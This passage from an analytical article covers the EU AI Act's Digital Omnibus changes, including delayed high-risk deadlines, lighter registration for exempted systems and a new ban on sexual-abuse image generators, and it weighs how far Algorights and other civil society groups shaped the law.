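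The legislators' reason for the delay was that standards were late and countries had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. The signatories had objected to standards because industry dominated their drafting. The act's dependence on standards also delayed protections the signatories had won.

The delay does not cover the articles on registration and the right to an explanation, so formally they have applied since August 2026. But they mostly concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not yet apply to Annex III, so they are likely to have little practical effect until December 2027.

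The high-risk rules will apply to systems put on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly after it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the company launched the ranking tool in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design, the tool could stay outside the rules for years. A benefits office could run a similar system for more than two and a half years before it had to comply.

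Other changes are smaller. Deployers may now reuse parts of a data protection assessment in their rights impact assessment, which saves work but could narrow the latter to questions of personal data. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring registration of systems whose providers claim an exception under Article 6. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that Parliament and Council refused and settled for a shorter form. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows that providers must still name the exception they rely on but no longer have to summarise their grounds. Outsiders will be able to see that the layout tool's provider claims it performs a narrow procedural task, but not the reasons for that claim.

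The Omnibus made the act stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The 2023 letter had not mentioned such systems. It is unclear whether Algorights, Lafede.cat or IA Ciudadana took a public position on the Omnibus.

### The question of influence

Some of the law matches what Algorights and its allies requested, but this does not show that they caused it. More than a hundred organisations had made many of the same demands in 2021. The legislators fully met only one of the letter's demands, that people be able to complain to an authority. The signatories acknowledged in the letter that the Council's position already allowed this. The Council had adopted that position in December 2022, five months before they wrote, so the letter cannot have led to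 it.

In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, says that it too successfully called for the right to an explanation. This is BEUC's own account, and it doesn't rule out help from others. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an analysis which found that the right entered the act with little discussion, which makes it harder to credit anyone.

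There is no publicly known direct evidence that the groups influenced the AI Act, such as an amendment in their own wording, minutes of a meeting at which negotiators changed their position, or a negotiator who named them as the reason. The closest is a reported meeting in May 2023 between IA Ciudadana and Spain's secretariat of state for AI, which suggests that the coalition had access to the government at the right time. However, the account of that meeting concerns the promised observatory, not the AI Act.

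Neither the successes nor the failures prove how much influence the campaign had. Without pressure from civil society, the final exceptions might have been wider, or the legislators might have agreed in 2026 to end the registration of exempted systems. Algorights was one of many organisations seeking similar changes, and nobody has shown how much it contributed.
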